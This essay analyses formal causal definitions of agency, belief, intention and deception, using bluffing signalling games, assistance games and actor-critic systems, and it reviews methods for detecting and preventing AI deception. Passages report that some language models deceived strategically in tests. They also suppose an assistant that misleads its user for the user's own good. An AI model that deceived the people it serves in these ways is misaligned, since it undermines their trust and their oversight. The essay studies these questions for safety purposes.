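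If more of the training patients had had this blood pressure, the range would be narrower. If such patients made up more than two thirds of the total and the success rates among them stayed the same, the whole range would lie above zero, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains.

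Weaker assumptions widen the range. The lower end falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the AI's picture of the training environment may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ). It falls to −0.64 if the AI's picture is accurate but the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the recorded outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good. If nothing links the AI's goal to the recorded outcome, the lower end is −1, and past behaviour provides no information about the choice. The same happens if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed and nothing is assumed about the nature of the change. Observing the AI in several environments helps, because fewer world models fit all the data.

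Bellot and colleagues assume from the start that the system is an agent, but their results also matter for finding agents. Suppose the medical AI keeps prescribing treatment 1 to patients on the second drug. It may be a frozen policy that can't respond, or it may have considered the change and concluded from model A that treatment 1 is still best. A switch to treatment 0 would show that it responds, but if it doesn't switch, both explanations remain possible.

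The bounds can help an experimenter choose a better test. The best intervention makes a different decision optimal under every world model that fits the data. If a well-informed system still doesn't switch, at least one assumption about it must be wrong. Perhaps it doesn't adapt, or it has a different goal. The experimenter would learn less from an intervention chosen at random, so choosing well would be especially useful when each experiment requires a new training run.

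### Degrees of goal-directedness

Another way to deal with frozen systems is to score the finished system directly instead of asking a yes-or-no question. MacDermott and colleagues do this with the predictive measure introduced earlier. Given a candidate utility function, they construct a family of imperfect agents that choose each action with probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility). Agents with a higher *β* pursue the goal more reliably, and an agent with *β* = 0 chooses at random. The score comes from the *β* that best predicts the system's behaviour.

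The mouse that sees the cheese approaches it 80% of the time. If getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1, the best value is *β* = ln 2, which predicts the 80–20 split exactly. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, and the difference is the score of 0.19 given earlier. Calculating this score doesn't require retraining the mouse, so a mouse that no longer learns can score as highly as one that is still learning.

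The score does not show whether the system would adapt. Because *β* can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum of 0.69. Similarly, the thermostat on the rewired heater now makes the wrong choice every time, so it is just as predictable, and as goal-directed by this measure, as it was before the rewiring. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative sign to any system that does worse than random. That would reveal the thermostat's failure, but only after someone had rewired the heater.

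They also made the goal in their cliff grid easier to reach by extending it from one square to as many as four along two edges. The best policy's score for the true reward fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for the goal. The score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best explained the same policy, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it were aiming only for those.

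The choice of variables matters even more for language models. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, because one can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. The experimenter has to choose something the text affects, such as what a reader comes to believe. A low score could then mean that the model has no goal, or that its goal concerns a variable the experimenter did not measure.

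Two later papers develop measures for language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that task performance reflects ability more than motivation, so it defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has. A model would count as less than fully goal-directed if it measured carefully when measuring was the whole task but carelessly when measuring was one step in a larger job. Its score would not drop if it failed because it couldn't measure at all. On four main tasks, most of the models tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed.

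The adaptation test needs the same correction. A language model that fails to change its plan after an intervention may have no goal that depends on the outcome, or it may be unable to find a better plan. Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents always play a best response, but an experimenter testing a real model would have to check separately that it can find one.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to an adaptation test. It starts with standard capability tests, then changes the agent's environment in controlled ways and adds tasks with several goals. The agent's behaviour was robust to changes that kept the difficulty the same and to tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. It was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant features that looked like goals. The study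 also uses probes, which try to read information about the goal from the model's internal activations before and after it reasons. The probes could help distinguish a model that has lost track of its goal from one that is pursuing the goal badly.

The agent was sensitive to irrelevant cues, and a newer model given the GPT-4 tests might be too. A sentence that guarantees an outcome might change the model's reply because it resembles an instruction or introduces a new topic, and the experimenter could mistake this for a response to the guarantee. A graded score also doesn't settle who can be a deceiver or a target, because someone would still have to decide how high a system must score to be either.

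## Who can be the deceiver and who the target

On a common philosophical definition, a deceiver intentionally causes someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* applies this idea to causal games. It defines belief and intention by how an agent would behave if its situation were different, so it adopts the adaptation test as its account of agency. On this account, a system that fails the test has no beliefs or intentions and therefore can be neither a deceiver nor a target.

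### Belief, intention and deception

An agent believes a proposition if

- it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and
- it would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

In the game between S and T, S is either strong or weak, and T wants to attack only weak players. T sees S defend and leaves S alone. T would also have left S alone after seeing that S was strong, and would have attacked after seeing that S was weak. T therefore believes that S is strong, and this belief is false if S is weak.

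This kind of belief does not require certainty. T may know that one player in ten is weak and spare every defender because the odds favour doing so. T still counts as believing of each defender that it is strong. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use the same definitions in a scheme for grading the risks of research on deceptive AI and call this kind of belief "acceptance". If an agent would act the same way whether a proposition was true or false, nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it believes the proposition.

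Ward and colleagues define intention exactly, and their test of the CoinRun players is the behavioural version of that definition. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still want to if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Bob therefore intends to get the money but does not intend to destroy the car.

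Now suppose that an agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂ instead. An outcome can explain why it chose π if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂ with the outcome guaranteed),

where EU is the agent's expected utility. To guarantee an outcome is to fix a variable at the value it would have had under π, whatever the agent does. The guarantee can be limited to certain settings, where a setting is one combination of values for all the game's random inputs. The game between S and T has two settings, one in which S is strong and one in which S is weak.

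The agent intentionally causes the outcome in a setting if the guarantee covers that setting and no guarantee covering fewer variables or fewer settings would be enough. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. In some settings the signal never arrives, and a submarine that picks its direction at random hits the mines anyway. The spy did not intentionally cause this, because the submarine would have gone there whatever the spy did.

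With these definitions, S deceives T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

S can deceive without lying, or even without saying anything. Starace and Soule built a deceptive character for a text-based role-playing game, and 95.8% of its successful deceptions used misdirection instead of false statements.

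The formal definition is weaker than the philosophical one in one respect, because S only has to intend T's decision rather than T's false belief. T's belief is not a variable in the game, so the definition cannot require S to intend it. S can therefore meet all three conditions without doing anything to mislead T.

Suppose that only 45% of players are strong, that T gains 1 for attacking a weak player or sparing a strong one, and that every S openly offers T 0.2 to hold off. T expects 0.55 from attacking and 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65 from accepting, so T accepts. T would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak, so it counts as believing that S is strong. A weak S intentionally caused T's decision by making the offer, and does not itself believe that S is strong. By the definition, S has deceived T, although T learned nothing about S's strength from the offer. Requiring S's action to contribute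 to the false belief would exclude this case.

### Intended outcomes lie on a path to the agent's utility

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the causal graph has a directed path from the agent's decision, through the outcome, to the agent's utility. Without a path from the decision to the outcome, the agent can't affect the outcome. If the outcome has no path to the utility, guaranteeing the outcome would not make any other policy more attractive.

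The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Ward and colleagues show that for any graph with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some probabilities and payoffs, but it may not under others. The graph alone can therefore rule out deception but can't establish it.

In the game, S's move influences T's move, which affects S's payoff, so S can intend T's decision. S cannot intend T's payoff, because nothing in the game depends on it. When a weak S bluffs, it lowers T's payoff as a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car.

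### What the definition requires of each player

The condition that S intentionally causes T's decision requires S to be an agent, because only an agent has a utility to compare across policies. In the behavioural version of the definition, S must change its policy once someone guarantees the outcome, which is a form of adaptation. The intention condition does not require T to be an agent, because S can intend the value of any variable it can affect.

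The false-belief condition applies only if T is an agent. T never sees S's type in the game, but the condition depends on what T would do if it did. An agent would choose whatever was then best for it, so its payoffs determine what it would do. A tripwire has only the equation "go off if someone retreats", which does not determine how the wire would respond to information about S's type. The condition that S does not believe the proposition does not itself require S to be an agent, since a rock also lacks the belief.

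S doesn't need to know that T is an agent, because Ward and colleagues judge what an agent intends by that agent's own model of the world. In one of their examples, a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend to kill his uncle in this way, because in his model the pedestrian was someone else. Now suppose S takes T for an automatic gun that fires at anyone who retreats. S's model still contains T's move and its effect on S, so S can intend that T hold off. T is in fact an agent with a false belief, so S deceives T without knowing that T is an agent. Few people would call this deception in the ordinary sense. If S instead tries to bluff a tripwire that it takes for a person, S intends the same outcome, but there is no target, and the definition has no category for a failed attempt.

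### The war game in numbers

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* calls this the war game. S is strong with probability 0.9. S gains 2 if T does not attack. S also gains 1 for doing what its type prefers, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. T gains 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one, and otherwise gains nothing. S knows its type, so it has four policies. The table gives S's expected payoff for each policy against three possible rules for T.

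| S's policy | T attacks only those who retreat | T never attacks | T attacks only those who defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Retreat if strong, defend if weak | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

If T attacks only those who retreat, S's best policy is to always defend. A strong S then gets 3 and a weak S gets 2, for an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. Under the honest policy, a weak S gets 1 because T attacks it, so the average is 2.8. T's rule is also a best response, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. T gets an average of 0.9 by sparing defenders and would get 0.1 by attacking them, and its plan for those who retreat doesn't affect its payoff because nobody retreats.

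The test for intention compares always defending with the honest policy. If T is guaranteed not to attack when S is weak, honesty is worth 3.0 to S, more than the 2.9 from always defending. A guarantee that covers only a strong S changes nothing, because T already does not attack a strong player who defends. S therefore intentionally causes T not to attack when S is weak, but not when S is strong. T falsely believes that a weak S is strong, and S does not believe this, so S deceives T in one run out of ten.

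S meets the last condition, oddly, because its behaviour reveals no belief about its type. It sees that it is weak, but it defends whatever its type. Starace and colleagues word this condition more strictly for algorithms, requiring that the algorithm's behaviour "would differ" if the proposition were true. S fails this version because a strong S would also defend. The stricter wording therefore excludes a bluffer who imitates a strong player perfectly, which seems a mistake.

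S's knowledge of its own type also affects whether it intends T's decision. An S that could not see its type would have only two policies, always defend and always retreat. Even with a guarantee that T would never attack, always retreating would earn 2.1, less than the 2.9 from always defending. The guarantee would give S no reason to change its policy, so S would not intend T's decision. S would therefore not be deceiving T, even though T would hold the same false belief about a weak S.

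### Two agents in the mechanised graph

In the object-level graph, *X* is S's type, *D_S* and *D_T* are the moves of S and T, and *U_S* and *U_T* are their payoffs. The graph has seven arrows. Three run from *X* to *D_S*, *U_S* and *U_T*, two from *D_S* to *D_T* and *U_S*, and two from *D_T* to *U_S* and *U_T*.

Kenton and colleagues do not analyse this game, but their algorithms apply to it directly. Eight mechanism edges could run into the two decision rules, and leave-one-out discovery finds five. In each of these experiments, every mechanism except the two in the first column stays fixed:

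| Edge | Experiment and response | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|
| *Ũ_S* → *D̃_S* | T attacks only those who retreat. Raise the value to S of doing what its type prefers from 1 to 3, and a weak S switches to retreating. | Yes |
| *D̃_T* → *D̃_S* | Change T's rule from attacking those who retreat to never attacking, and a weak S switches to retreating. | No |
| *Ũ_T* → *D̃_T* | S always defends. Reverse T's payoffs so that it gains by attacking strong players, and T attacks defenders. | Yes |
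| *X̃* → *D̃_T* | S always defends. Lower the probability that S is strong from 0.9 to 0.4, and T attacks defenders. | No |
| *D̃_S* → *D̃_T* | Change S's policy from honest to always retreating, and T stops attacking those who retreat. | No |

Three of these edges are not terminal because each response depends on a downstream effect. S would ignore T's rule if attacks did not affect S's payoff. T would ignore the proportion of strong players if S's type did not affect T's payoff, and would ignore S's rule if T could not see S's move.

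The other three possible edges do not exist. The proportion of strong players does not matter to S, because S knows its own type before it moves. Once the experimenter has fixed a player's rule, that player's payoff does not matter to the other player. Algorithm 3, which traces paths in the game graph, gives the same five edges.

The two terminal edges form separate groups, one with S's move and payoff and the other with T's, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents if the modeller has included both payoffs as variables. Either agent could in principle be a deceiver or a target, but T moves last and can't affect S's move, so by the path condition T can't intend S's decision. This leaves S as the only possible deceiver and T as the only possible target.

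### Both types retreating: the same agents without deception

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes only the equilibrium in which S always defends, but the payoff table implies a second, in which S always retreats and T attacks only those who defend. S earns 2.1, its highest payoff against this policy. T sees only players who retreat, and since nine in ten of them are strong, it does best to spare them. T loses nothing by its policy of attacking defenders, because nobody defends. These are the game's only equilibria in which neither player randomises.

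The five edges, the two agents and their possible roles are the same in both equilibria, because each test for a mechanism edge into one player's rule involves either fixing the other player's rule or deliberately changing it.

A weak S still leaves T with a false belief. T spares S, as it would after seeing that S was strong, and would have attacked after seeing that S was weak. S retreats whatever its type, so its behaviour again reveals no belief about its strength. Whether this is deception therefore depends on whether a weak S intends T's decision, which means comparing the 2.1 from always retreating with S's three other policies under various guarantees:

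| Alternative policy | No guarantee | No attack if S is weak | No attack if S is strong | No attack on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Always defend | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Retreat if strong, defend if weak | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

For the first two alternatives, the smallest guarantee that raises the payoff to 2.1 is that T will not attack a strong S. The payoff under the third never reaches 2.1, so that alternative gives S no intention. When S is strong, S therefore intends T not to attack, but T's belief is true. When S is weak, T's belief is false, but S does not intend T's decision. By these definitions, S does not deceive T about its type in either setting.

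The result makes sense because a strong S would rather defend and retreats only to avoid an attack, whereas a weak S prefers to retreat and gets the highest payoff in the game, 3, by doing so.

The result also depends on treating the two settings separately. The worked example in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* fixes T's policy to never attack, which guarantees the outcome in both settings at once. This shortcut gives the right answer when S always defends. When S always retreats, it raises the value of honesty from 1.2 to 3.0 without showing that the whole increase comes from the setting in which S is strong. An experimenter who overlooked this would wrongly conclude that S is deceptive when weak.

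This equilibrium is less plausible than the other. T's threat to attack defenders makes sense only if T would take an unexpected defender to be weak. But a weak S already gets the highest possible payoff by retreating, so it has nothing to gain by defending, while a strong S would gain if T spared it. If T reasons this way, it will take a defender to be strong and will have no reason to attack. The equilibrium still shows that identifying the agents establishes who could deceive whom but not whether anyone does, which depends on the policies they adopt.

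### A target whose policy never changes

If we replace T with a tripwire that goes off when someone retreats, the three edges into *D̃_T* disappear, because the tripwire's rule never responds to anything. *D_T* becomes a chance variable. *U_T* does too, because no rule responds to it any more, so S is the only agent left.

S's payoffs are unchanged, so a weak S still intends the wire not to go off. But the wire has no beliefs, so S has avoided a trap without deceiving anyone.

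*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a setup close to this case. S is trained with a minimal form of reinforcement learning, in which S tries policies over several games with randomly drawn settings. T does not learn and keeps its policy from the Nash equilibrium. The paper justifies this by considering only games in which S can rarely gain from deception, so T's best policy is to keep trusting S's signal.

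The paper tests two ways to prevent deception, path-specific objectives and shielding. Path-specific objectives remove the arrow from S's move to T's move during training, so by the path condition S can't intend T's decision. Shielding starts from a policy known to be safe and accepts a better one only if it passes a deception check. The check goes through every setting, looking for one where all three conditions hold.

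In the war game, S learns to deceive if nothing prevents it, but with either method it learns the best honest policy. The methods give different results in the second game, where S sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to T, who bets on the number. S usually gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten it can gain more if T's bet is wrong in a particular way. S learns to report the number truthfully with shielding, but learns nothing useful with path-specific objectives, because influencing T is its only way to gain anything. The paper presents both games as a proof of concept and notes that the best policies are easy to work out without training.

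Under the adaptation test, the T in these experiments is a chance variable like the tripwire, because its rule would stay the same if weak players became common or if its payoffs changed. Yet the deception check attributes beliefs to T. In the war game, the fixed rule covers only what T does when S defends or retreats. The claim that T would attack a player it had seen to be weak comes from T's payoffs. T therefore counts as an agent only because its policy was derived as the best choice for a player with those payoffs. Treating T as an agent for this reason amounts to including its creation process in the system.

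Fixing T's policy makes little difference in the war game, because attacking only those who retreat is a best response both to an honest S and to an S that always defends. A T that could learn would therefore have no reason to change its policy.

The results would be less reliable if S had more opportunities to deceive, for example if 60% of players were weak. Against the fixed T, always defending would give S a payoff of 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, while honesty would give 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. S would therefore learn to bluff, and T would keep sparing every defender, for a payoff of 0.4. A T that could adapt would attack defenders, for a payoff of 0.6, and the bluff would stop working. An experiment with a fixed target could make deception look more profitable than it would be against a real agent.

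Ruling out every frozen system as a target is also questionable. Suppose T sometimes saw S's type during training and learned the rule "attack if S is visibly weak, spare S if it is visibly strong, and otherwise attack only those who retreat". Its trainers then freeze it. An experimenter can reveal S's type to T in a single run and watch what T does, so both parts of the definition of belief have clear answers. But the rule no longer changes, so T still fails the adaptation test.

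The two tests differ because belief depends on how T's actions vary with what it observes, while agency depends on whether T's rule varies with the consequences of its actions. This T is excluded by the requirement that T be an agent, not by the definition of belief itself. For someone who wants to know whether a bank's frozen fraud detector can be fooled, the definition of belief may be more useful without that requirement.

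### A frozen signaller and intent at the level of design

Suppose instead that engineers train S until it always defends, then freeze it, while T can still adapt. The edges into *D̃_S* disappear, leaving T as the only agent, so there is no longer a deceiver. T still has the same false belief about a weak S, and its expected payoff is still 0.9, compared with 1.0 against an honest S.

A frozen S fails the intention condition. It follows the same policy even if T is certain to hold off when S is weak, so by Ward and colleagues' behavioural test it intends nothing. If the engineers retrained S with that guarantee in place, it would learn to be honest, because honesty would then earn 3.0 instead of 2.8. S therefore meets the condition if the system includes its training.

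Starace and colleagues instead assess intent "at the design level". They count an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. Their example is a game character that infers what a player wants, inverts the result to produce a false profile, and then gives advice that suits the false profile. The inversion's only purpose is to steer players away from their own goals. An assessor can see this from the design without checking whether the character would adapt, so the same assessment applies if the character has been frozen.

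By the same reasoning, a frozen S that someone built to bluff would meet the intention condition. Starace and colleagues also hold developers responsible for an algorithm's deceptive function even if they were unaware of it. Separately, they deliberately leave a researcher's motives out of their risk grading, so a character built to teach players to spot manipulation gets the same grade as an identical one built to exploit them.

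Assessing intent from a system's design takes much less work than retraining the system, but "intent" then refers to the designers' reasons for choosing the architecture. If those reasons make the character a deceiver, one could just as well call the designers the deceivers and the character their tool. The adaptation test supports this second description when the finished system is frozen and its designers would have built it differently for a different game.

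The two approaches can also disagree. Suppose the engineers trained S only to earn a high payoff and never thought about bluffing. They chose the architecture to earn payoffs, so it is unclear whether S's effect on T counts as intended at the level of design. Retraining S with the guarantee would still reveal the intention, because S would become honest. Starace and colleagues emphasise such cases, citing tests in which several language models deceived strategically although nobody had designed or trained them to. For such systems, what the designers wanted is a poor guide to whether there is a deceiver.

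## One decision-maker or several

These results assume that the signaller S and T are separate agents. Algorithm 2 distinguishes agents by colour, giving decisions and utilities the same colour when terminal edges connect their mechanisms. This rule can merge two agents into one, so that neither can count as deceiving the other. It can also split a system that works as a whole into parts, none of which intends to influence anyone.

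### A human and a robot with one utility

In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preference without knowing what it is. The human knows the preference, θ, and makes two decisions, *H*₁ and *H*₂. The robot makes two decisions, *B*₁ and *B*₂, after seeing what the human does. All four decisions affect a single utility variable, *U*, which both players try to maximise.

If an experimenter changes which outcomes *U* rewards, the human and the robot both have reason to change their rules. Both terminal tests give the same results as they did for the mouse and its cheese, so terminal edges run from *Ũ* to all four decision rules, and Algorithm 2 gives everything one colour. Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanised graph is correct but the colouring is wrong, because the game breaks their first assumption, that each connected group belongs to exactly one agent.

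The merger hides any deception between the two. Suppose the robot orders dinner, and the human likes mild food with probability 0.5, medium with 0.1 and hot with 0.4. The robot's panel has only two buttons, "mild" and "hot". The right dish is worth 1 to both players. If the human likes medium, a mild dish is worth 0.6 and a hot one 0.2. If the human likes mild, a medium dish is worth 0.6. Any other wrong dish is worth 0.

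A human who likes medium does best by pressing "mild". Five out of six people who press that button like mild food, so the robot orders a mild dish, which gets it 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.93 on average. A medium dish would get it only 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 1 ≈ 0.67.

If we treat the players as two agents, a human who likes medium deceives the robot:

- The robot has a false belief. It acts as it would after seeing that the human likes mild food, and it would have ordered medium after seeing otherwise.
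- The human intends the robot's order. Pressing "hot" would reduce the value of the dinner from 0.6 to 0.2, but would cost nothing if the robot were certain to order mild anyway.
- The human does not believe the proposition, in the same sense as the bluffing S, whose behaviour was the same whatever its type.

Once Algorithm 2 has merged the players, the same agent presses the button and orders the food. The lie no longer has a separate deceiver and target, so the definition of deception does not apply.

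Nobody loses by this lie, but the colouring would also miss a robot that knew something the human did not and misled the human for the human's own good. An assistant that shared its user's goals perfectly could still do this, and many users would object.

### Would sufficient recall separate them?

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might fix the colouring, citing Milch and Koller's *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2008). *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) defines an agent as having sufficient recall if the arrows between its own decision rules in the mechanised graph never form a cycle.

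Sufficient recall is weaker than perfect recall, under which an agent remembers all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives an example in which the decision-maker forgets past decisions but still has sufficient recall. Game theorists use the condition because it makes games tractable. Hammond and colleagues note that a game always has a Nash equilibrium if every agent has sufficient recall. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) states that equilibria are easier to compute when there are no cycles among the decision rules at all.

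Kenton and colleagues leave open whether the sufficient recall condition would separate the human from the robot, but in the dinner example it does. If the robot started ordering hot food in response to "mild" and mild food in response to "hot", the human would have to swap buttons, so an arrow runs from the robot's rule to the human's. If the human swapped buttons, the robot would have to swap dishes, so an arrow also runs the other way. A merged agent therefore has a cycle among its rules and lacks sufficient recall. Taken separately, the human and the robot have one rule each, so neither has a cycle.

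The full game has four rules. Suppose that both players see and remember every move, but only the human knows θ. Koller and Milch's path test then gives these arrows:

- Every later rule matters to every earlier one, because what is best now depends on what will happen next.
- *H*₁'s rule matters to both of the robot's, and *H*₂'s rule matters to *B*₂'s, because the robot has to work out what the human's moves reveal about θ.
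- No other earlier rule matters to a later one. The human already knows θ, and the robot's own moves reveal nothing about it that the robot has not already seen.

*H*₁ therefore forms a cycle with *B*₁ and another with *B*₂, and *H*₂ forms one with *B*₂. If there are only two agents, *B*₁ and *B*₂ must go together because neither can join *H*₁, and *H*₂ must join *H*₁ because it can't join *B*₂. So the only division into two agents that has sufficient recall is the correct one, human and robot.

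To get this result, the repair needs an extra rule, such as "use as few agents as possible", since four agents with one decision each would also pass. The result also depends on memory. If the human forgot the first move before making the second, there would be a cycle between *H*₁ and *H*₂, and the repair would treat the human as two agents.

If the robot could see θ, the human's rule would no longer matter to it, the cycles would disappear, and the players would wrongly stay merged. This error matters less for deception, because the human could no longer mislead the robot about θ. The repair detects the kind of cycle that arises when one player has private information that affects the shared utility and signals it to the other. In the same situation, the player with the information could lie about it.

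A harder case is a person who writes a note in the evening and reads it the next morning, having forgotten everything else. The evening decision depends on something the person can't see when making the morning decision, as with the human and the robot. The two systems have the same mechanised graph, so no colouring rule based on this graph alone can give one agent for the forgetful person and two for the human and robot. Anyone who adopts the repair must accept that forgetting can turn one person into two agents.

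### A test that leaves both rules free

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask when a model with one agent correctly predicts the behaviour of several. The one-agent model must be a valid *abstraction* of the detailed model with several agents, meaning that both give the same results after every intervention they have in common.

In one example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two players share a utility. Each chooses 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. Both get 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two players who each respond to the other's rule can also both end up choosing 0, because switching alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to nothing. Since the detailed two-player model has two solutions and the one-agent model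 has one, they conclude that the two players do not form a single agent.

The conclusion changes if each player chooses as a first mover, expecting the other to adapt. Both then choose 1, and the one-agent model is valid. On this view, whether two players are one agent depends both on whether they share a goal and on how each takes the other into account.

An experiment based on this example could tell the two cases apart. The payoffs start reversed, so that both players choose 0 and get 2, and then switch to the payoffs above. A single planner will change both choices to 1, while two players who each take the other's rule as given will stay at 0. Leave-one-out discovery can't reveal this difference, since it fixes one player's rule whenever it tests the other's. The forgetful person might also count as one agent in this experiment, by planning in the evening how to read the note.

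Kenton and colleagues assume that every intervention has exactly one solution, which rules out this kind of game, so the example does not contradict their theorems. But people and machines with a common goal do get stuck in this way, and a method for counting agents should handle such cases.

### An actor and a critic

The colouring can also find more agents than expected. In the actor-critic system mentioned at the start, an actor chooses an action *A*. The action affects a state *Z*, which determines a reward *R*. A critic supplies *Q*, a list with one score for each action. The actor's utility is *Y* = *Q*(*A*), the score of the action it takes. The critic's utility is *W* = −(*R* − *Y*)², which is highest when the score matches the reward.

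Suppose action 0 leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7. The reward is 1 with probability 0.9 in the good state and with probability 0.1 in the bad state. An accurate critic gives action 0 a score of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 and action 1 a score of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, so the actor takes action 1.

When the experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic's best scores become 0.66 and 0.26, so there is an arrow from *Z̃* to *Q̃*. But if the experimenter holds the critic's old scores fixed, the actor still takes action 1, because it still gets a score of 0.66 for doing so. The swap therefore affects the actor only through the critic, and there is no arrow from *Z̃* to *Ã*.

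Kenton and colleagues discuss these two pairs and a few others, and tracing paths with Algorithm 3 gives the rest:

| Mechanism that changes | Does the actor's rule respond? | Does the critic's rule respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the action on the state | No | Yes |
| Effect of the state on the reward | No | Yes |
| Score the actor receives (*Y*) | Yes, terminal | Yes |
| Critic's accuracy (*W*) | No | Yes, terminal |
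| The other component's rule | Yes | Yes |

The two terminal edges do not connect, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents. The actor pursues high scores and the critic pursues accuracy, but neither pursues the reward.

Christiano's objection arises from a diagram in which the critic is the only agent and the action is a chance variable. Under a standard single-agent analysis, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path from its decision to its utility. The critic's path is *Q* → *Y* → *W*, which includes neither the state nor the reward, so the analysis wrongly implies that the critic has no incentive to influence either.

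Kenton and colleagues show that this diagram is wrong because it leaves out the actor's decision and utility. But the corrected diagram does not restore the missing incentive, because the actor's path, *A* → *Y*, also avoids the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues say that the single-agent analysis doesn't apply to two agents, and that a new concept would have to capture the combined influence of the actor and the critic.

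They also offer a third diagram that leaves out the critic, *Q*, *Y* and *W*, so only *A* → *Z* → *R* remains. The experimenter can no longer hold the critic's scores fixed, so swapping the effects of the actions now changes the actor's rule. A terminal edge runs from *R̃* to *Ã*, and the method finds one agent that pursues the reward. In the forum discussion of the post by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton uses this system as an example of how the number of agents can change when a modeller uses fewer variables.

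Kenton and colleagues call the one-agent diagram an accurate but less detailed description of the same system. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the earlier paper gave no argument for this, and they prove it. They show that whatever probabilities the experimenter sets for the effects of the actions and for the rewards, the detailed model and the one-agent model produce the same action, which maximises the expected reward in the one-agent model.

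The proof relies on a critic that scores *both* actions accurately, but the critic's utility, *W*, depends only on the score of the action that the actor takes. Suppose the critic scores action 0 correctly at 0.26 and action 1 wrongly at 0.1. The actor then takes action 0, and the critic's error about action 1 does not affect *W*. Neither the actor nor the critic gains by changing only its own rule, so the expected reward stays at 0.26 when 0.66 is available. The one-agent model is therefore correct only if something, such as occasional random actions by the actor, forces the critic to learn about actions that the actor would not otherwise take.

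### A signaller made of two components

The choice between these diagrams determines whether there is a deceiver. The calculation below replaces the state with a target's decision and uses the payoffs from the war game.

The signaller S now consists of an actor and a critic. The actor sees whether S is strong or weak, then defends or retreats. T sees the move and decides whether to attack. S's payoff in the war game becomes the reward *R*. The critic has a score for each of the four combinations of type and move, and the actor's utility is the score for the combination that occurs.

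T attacks only those who retreat. A critic that scores everything accurately gives these values:

| Type | Defend | Retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 |

The actor therefore defends whether it is weak or strong. T spares it and, when S is weak, falsely believes that S is strong, just as when S was a single agent.

An agent can intend T's decision only if a path runs from the agent's decision, through T's decision, to the agent's utility. The actor's move affects T's decision, which affects the reward and then the critic's accuracy, but no arrow leads from T's decision to the actor's score. The paths from the critic's scores to *Y* and *W* do not pass through T's decision. The scores influence the actor during learning, but not within a run. So neither the actor nor the critic can intend T's decision, and neither can deceive T.

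In the one-agent diagram, the path runs from the move through T's decision to the reward, so the combined signaller can intend T's decision. To check whether it does, compare always defending with the honest policy, under which a weak S retreats:

| Whose utility | Always defend | Honest | Honest, with T certain to spare a weak S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's (the score) | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Combined signaller's (the reward) | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

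The guarantee affects the reward but not the actor's score, which is 1 for a weak S that retreats whatever T does. This effect on the reward means that the combined signaller intends T to hold off when S is weak, and it deceives T, as the undivided S did.

The behaviour is identical in both descriptions, and so is T's false belief. An analyst who looked only at the detailed diagram would find no deceiver, and a developer could get this result by putting the critic, which evaluates moves, and the actor, which makes them, in separate boxes. The combined description is better for assessing deception because it correctly predicts what would make the system honest. If T were certain to spare a weak S throughout training, an accurate critic would raise its score for retreating when weak from 1 to 3, and the actor would start to retreat.

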